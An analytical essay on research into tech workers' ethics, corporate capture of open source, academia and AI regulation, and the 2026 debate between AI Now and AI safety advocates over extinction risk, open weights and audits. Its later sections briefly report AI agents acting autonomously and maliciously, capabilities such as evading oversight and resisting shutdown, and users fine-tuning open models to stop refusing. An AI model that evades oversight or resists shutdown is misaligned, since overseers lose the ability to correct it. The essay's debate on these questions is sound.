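In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses came up most often, with 17 responses, followed by privacy with 14, advertising with 13 and surveillance with 11. What happened after an engineer raised a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. When one engineer found an error in a safety simulation for cranes, his company investigated at once. The same engineer worked on software that rounded a property's GPS coordinates and could therefore wrongly deny its owner flood insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

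Respondents with savings or no dependents found it easier to take actions such as quitting. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they quit and don't find another job quickly.

Engineers may also keep quiet in front of colleagues. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had 16 people, in three corporate teams and one activist group, play a card game about what could go wrong with imagined technologies. They then interviewed all but one of the players. The corporate staff said that discussions at work usually stayed within "scope", meaning problems the team thought it could act on, preferably with a technical fix. Some avoided certain subjects when managers were present. Players spoke more openly during the game, partly because they weren't discussing a real product. One man told his teammates for the first time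 that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. The researchers conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, but may help employees find allies.

The flood insurance case supports Widder's conclusion that ethics tools do little unless workers gain power or regulation restrains their employers. The engineer had already spotted the problem and designed a solution, so an ethics checklist would not have helped.

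It is unclear how often this happens. People with a grievance were more likely to answer the survey, and they described events from memory. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time. None of the three studies compared products built with and without ethics tools, which would be the obvious way to test whether the tools have little effect. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) both draw on the finding about divided responsibility but don't replicate it.

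The interviews also include several cases in which staff did change or stop a product:

- A team removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn face detection into a system for identifying people.
- The team asked to track garment workers kept giving the project low priority until the client gave up.
- A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded managers to abandon facial identification for a simpler task, by arguing that the team was understaffed.
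- An engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software, and management reconsidered it.

These cases show that individual engineers have more power than Widder's conclusion alone suggests, but that this power is fragile. The garment client could have taken the job to another company, and the researcher won by talking about staffing instead of surveillance.

Collective action has sometimes achieved more. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Whittaker, one of the organizers, left the company the following year. But in 2025 Google dropped the pledge against AI weapons that it had made after the protests.

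AI Now's recent labor work also emphasizes organizing, which its 2025 report *Artificial Power* recommends as a defense against the industry's influence. The institute has since worked with unions on the People's AI Action Plan and taken its labor work to Congress. The institute's labor work includes people whose employers use AI to manage or replace them, a far larger group than the engineers in Widder's studies.

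Some evidence also supports the regulatory half of Widder's conclusion. Nearly half of the 27 engineers in the supply chain study brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which had made privacy a normal subject at work. Their attention did not always extend much further. One military researcher worried about statistical bias in weapons but was less concerned about whom his customers would aim them at.

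Widder and Wong suggest borrowing from the rules for physical goods. The United States bans imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they weren't made with forced labor. Governments could also refuse to buy AI from suppliers that don't disclose how they treat their data workers. Widder and Wong acknowledge doubts that disclosure alone changes suppliers' behavior. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would go further, because OpenAI could no longer answer questions about its labelers' pay by pointing to Sama.

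## Corporate capture and the dispute with AI safety advocates

Import bans and disclosure rules must pass legislatures that the largest technology companies lobby. Widder, Whittaker and West believe that these companies have captured a good part of the debate over AI, along with many open source projects and much academic research. This is a stronger claim than that a company spent money on something and benefited. To support it, a critic needs evidence that the company changed the outcome, and that the change harmed the people a project, a field or a law is supposed to serve.

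### Open source projects

Microsoft executives called open source software a "short-term revenue and platform threat" in internal memos from 1998, which later leaked. Widder and colleagues argue that large companies have since found it more profitable to take part in open source than to oppose it, and they give four examples.

In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in Linux, an open source operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. IBM's motive was selfish, but Linux stayed free for anyone to use, including IBM's competitors. Widder and Whittaker don't identify any decision about Linux that IBM's money changed, so this example is evidence of influence at most.

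The evidence about Google is much better. Google bought the Android operating system in 2005 and released it as open source in 2007. Developers wrote apps for it, which attracted customers. In 2022 the UK's competition authority concluded that the mobile market was effectively a duopoly. Android's open license had encouraged competition among apps, but had not made it easier to develop a rival operating system. The European Commission fined Google more than $4 billion over Android, partly for contracts that barred phone makers who wanted Google's own apps from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. The license let anyone create such a version, but the contracts took away most of its potential market. Google captured the market around Android rather than the project itself, which it already owned.

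DocumentDB, Amazon's rival to MongoDB, is a weaker example, because losing customers to Amazon is closer to ordinary competition. The working paper in places calls DocumentDB a fork, meaning a version that starts from a copy of the original code, but even a fork would have left the MongoDB company in control of its own project. The company had already changed its license in 2018 to make it harder for cloud companies to profit from its software.

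A foundation now runs PyTorch, but Widder and colleagues argue that Meta still gains indirect power from it, because students and researchers learn to build AI in a way that suits the company. This is plausible but hard to measure. A better test would use PyTorch's public record of proposed changes, which Widder and colleagues did not examine. It would be capture if Meta's employees regularly rejected good changes that would have helped a competitor's chips.

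### Academic research

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) compares the technology industry's influence over AI research with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. The military shaped what academics studied, and dissenters risked punishment. Whittaker argues that technology companies are now in a similar position. Researchers who want to study large AI systems depend on the companies' data and computing, so the companies can influence what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. She also accuses the industry of trying to silence its critics inside and outside universities.

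*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) collects figures on how close academic AI research and industry have become. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 70 percent in 2020. Seven of the 12 board members of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had corporate affiliations in 2025. The share of papers with Big Tech authors at NeurIPS and another major conference rose from 13 to 47 percent in the decade to 2018–19, but the sample included only highly cited papers, so the last figure overstates industry's share of the whole field.

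None of this shows that companies changed the research. A new PhD who joins Google may study what she would have studied at a university, with better equipment. Showing capture would require comparing researchers' work before and after they took company money, or checking whether company-funded papers reach conclusions more favorable to the industry than independent papers on the same question.

Widder's work on military funding helps explain how funders can influence research. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) searched US Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. They were especially interested in "basic research", which has no particular application in view and which many academics consider morally safer than work on weapons. In one fellowship call, the department invites "blue sky" research but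 requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". In a call for historically Black colleges, the Army suggests that research on lidar, which uses lasers to sense objects, could support artillery targeting. Applicants therefore have good reason to describe their work in terms of its military uses.

Many calls also follow a pattern the researchers name "one small problem". The military praises a method, points out a limitation and offers money to fix it. In a 2021 call, for instance, it praised reinforcement learning's success at chess and Go but doubted that the method would work on "problems of practical interest".

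The influence runs in both directions. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the military complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls excluded it. After about 2020, as AI gained standing in universities and companies, the military's calls began to describe it as inevitable. One fellowship program's stated purpose for connecting brains to machines shifted from helping people recover from brain injuries to integrating soldiers with AI systems.

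Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment", a more careful term than "capture" because it doesn't imply that one side is in charge. They studied grant calls, not the resulting grants, so they can't say what the winners did with the money. A mathematician might add a paragraph about the battlefield to her application and then do the work she had already planned. But Carnegie Mellon, where Widder earned his doctorate, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department, so it can't easily ignore what the department wants.

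### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

Widder, Whittaker and West wrote their 2023 paper because they found it odd that the loudest calls to exempt open source AI from the European Union's AI Act came from many of the companies that open AI was supposed to threaten. Google told the EU that the Act would have "a chilling effect on open collaboration". The head of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar case, as did a trade group whose members include IBM and Oracle.

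LAION, a German nonprofit that builds open datasets, also campaigned against the rules. It argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can audit it. But the rules it opposed included risk assessments and documentation, much of what an auditor would need. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat pointed out that an exemption could also hurt small firms by shifting the legal duties onto whoever fine-tunes the model. In the hiring example, the startup would have to answer for weaknesses in a model that Meta trained.

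The evidence of lobbying is strong, but the evidence that it captured the law is mixed. The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses open source models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, and even exempt developers must publish a summary of their training data. The companies and nonprofits like LAION each got part of what they wanted, so it is hard to say whose influence mattered. Comparing successive drafts of the Act with each group's submissions would help.

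Widder and Whittaker's reasoning from corporate interests also has a weakness. They argue that Microsoft gained both from GitHub's campaign for open source exemptions and from the campaign by OpenAI, its close partner, to license powerful future models. Both claims could be true, but if a company benefits whichever position it supports, its interests can't explain why it chose one over the other.

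### Danger claims and the companies that make them

OpenAI justified its licensing proposal by citing the danger of future models. Widder and colleagues don't dismiss such dangers, and they call concern about the misuse of open models "justified", partly because people can fine-tune these models on a small scale without much expertise. But they ask why a model would be less dangerous when a customer gets it through a cloud contract with Microsoft or Google. They also argue that warnings about danger benefit the companies that issue them by making their products seem powerful and supporting rules that hold back competitors.

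Their main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 because people might use it to generate abusive or deceptive text. A graduate student had replicated it by June but decided not to publish. Researchers at Brown University published their own replication in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. Holding the model back had delayed public access by nine months at most, and the fears about it look exaggerated now. We can infer little from this about today's models, which can do far more.

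In May 2023 OpenAI opposed "burdensome" licenses and audits for existing models but supported them for much more capable ones. Widder and colleagues see this as using regulation to hold back competitors, since the rules would apply to anyone who tried to overtake GPT-4. Their suspicion is fair, but a company that sincerely feared only future models would have taken the same position.

### AI Now's position in 2026

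The argument over extinction became much louder in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade.

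AI Now's staff have tried to shift the discussion away from extinction and abstract risk. In a WIRED feature on AI safety in November, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, according to the institute's summary. In a New York Times discussion in October, Kate Brennan, a senior director, called for less talk of abstract risk and more of the harm that AI companies already do. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the institute, responded to reports of AI systems going rogue by blaming companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. So the institute does think AI is dangerous, but it sees the danger mostly as corporate negligence, which existing engineering standards already address.

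Critics outside the institute go further. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the extinction claims overblown and says "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She thinks companies want to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing law. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that talk of future risks drew politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes while they were negotiating the AI Act. If that was the intent, it largely failed, because the final Act regulates AI in hiring and other sensitive uses and puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

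Khlaaf's complaint about evidence has some academic support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to substantiate them, including speculative calculations of catastrophe. However, a review of this kind would miss the many tests of new models that AI companies and research institutes publish themselves.

Khlaaf's appeal to risk assessment also places a burden on the companies. Before a nuclear plant opens, engineers list the ways it could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and show that the safeguards are adequate. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate and would not count as such an assessment. But the operator has to show that the plant is safe, and nobody else has to prove that it will melt down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar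 comparison with a Boeing safety chief who tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. By the standards Khlaaf recommends, a developer that can't show its model is safe shouldn't deploy it, even if the extinction claims are unsubstantiated.

### Replies from safety advocates

The replies that follow are general arguments from the debate over AI risk, and none is a direct answer to Widder.

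Safety advocates have a good answer to the question about cloud contracts. Every request to a hosted model goes through the host's computers, so the host can screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, keep a log and close the account of someone who keeps trying to build a weapon. If testers find a way around the safeguards, the host can fix it for all users at once. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then share the altered copy. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can't recall the weights.

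This argument depends on the host actually keeping watch and on a banned customer being unable to open another account. A host that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a competitor, and its logs may contain a hospital's patient records, drawbacks that matter a great deal to Widder and Whittaker. Safety advocates want someone to have this control, while political economists worry about which companies will have it.

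Moonshot faced a version of this problem in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November.

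The case shows that an open developer can take precautions that still work after people download the model. Training the model not to refuse doesn't give a user access to material that the model never learned. But a user could fine-tune it on attack material from elsewhere, and it is already good at hacking without that material, probably because it is good at programming in general. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, it could have offered the stronger version to security firms it trusted and refused everyone else. Instead, defenders got a slightly weaker tool, and Moonshot can no longer take it away from attackers. On this evidence, the safety advocates are right that release carries an additional risk. The size of that risk depends on how much damage attackers do with Kimi that they couldn't have done with the alternatives, which test scores don't measure.

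Another reply is that a claim can be both profitable and true. Sunscreen makers benefit from warnings about skin cancer, and the warnings are still correct. A company's financial interest is a good reason to look for other evidence, and some of those warning about AI have less to gain. Coxon gave up his job. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, isn't entirely independent, because he was about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, but he changed his mind after years of expecting AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

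Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first need to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the finding may not stay true for long.

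Even if claims about AI's dangers began as marketing, they have become a liability for the companies by encouraging people to propose severe limits on them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 130,000 people have signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, citing the developers' own view that the technology could cause extinction.

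A critic could answer that companies can welcome licensing and still fight a ban. One test is therefore whether a company supports rules that would restrict its own current models. OpenAI's position in 2023 fails that test. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies and governments cooperate to pace development and bring in more outside observers. His proposal does better because it would restrict Anthropic too. Still, slowing development tends to benefit whichever company is ahead. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that such calls may be self-serving, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

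### Common ground

The two camps agree on more than their disputes suggest. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that warns against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a concern AI Now shares. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines the two positions, using the possibility of catastrophe to question why private companies have so much power over the future.

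Both sides also object to the race between companies. Widder and colleagues argue that competition leads a few large firms to release models before anyone has examined them properly. They add that relying on so few models is itself a safety problem, because a flaw in one can affect everyone who uses it.

Both sides also support outside audits. Alli Finn of AI Now said of technology companies' climate pledges that "we can't trust them to grade their own homework", and most safety advocates would say the same about tests for dangerous abilities. The two groups would probably want auditors to look for different things, since AI Now cares about discrimination, working conditions and energy use, while safety advocates worry more about cyberattacks and models that evade control. But for either purpose an auditor would need access to the developer's training data, internal tests and incident records,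 so the two groups could campaign for the same legal powers.

The two sides would still disagree about what to do when an auditor finds that a model is too dangerous to release. Safety advocates would leave the weights with the developer. Widder, Whittaker and West deny that a more concentrated market is the best answer, even if open models prove more dangerous. A publicly owned host might satisfy both sides, because it could monitor users and withdraw access without strengthening Big Tech, but it would also give a government the users' logs.
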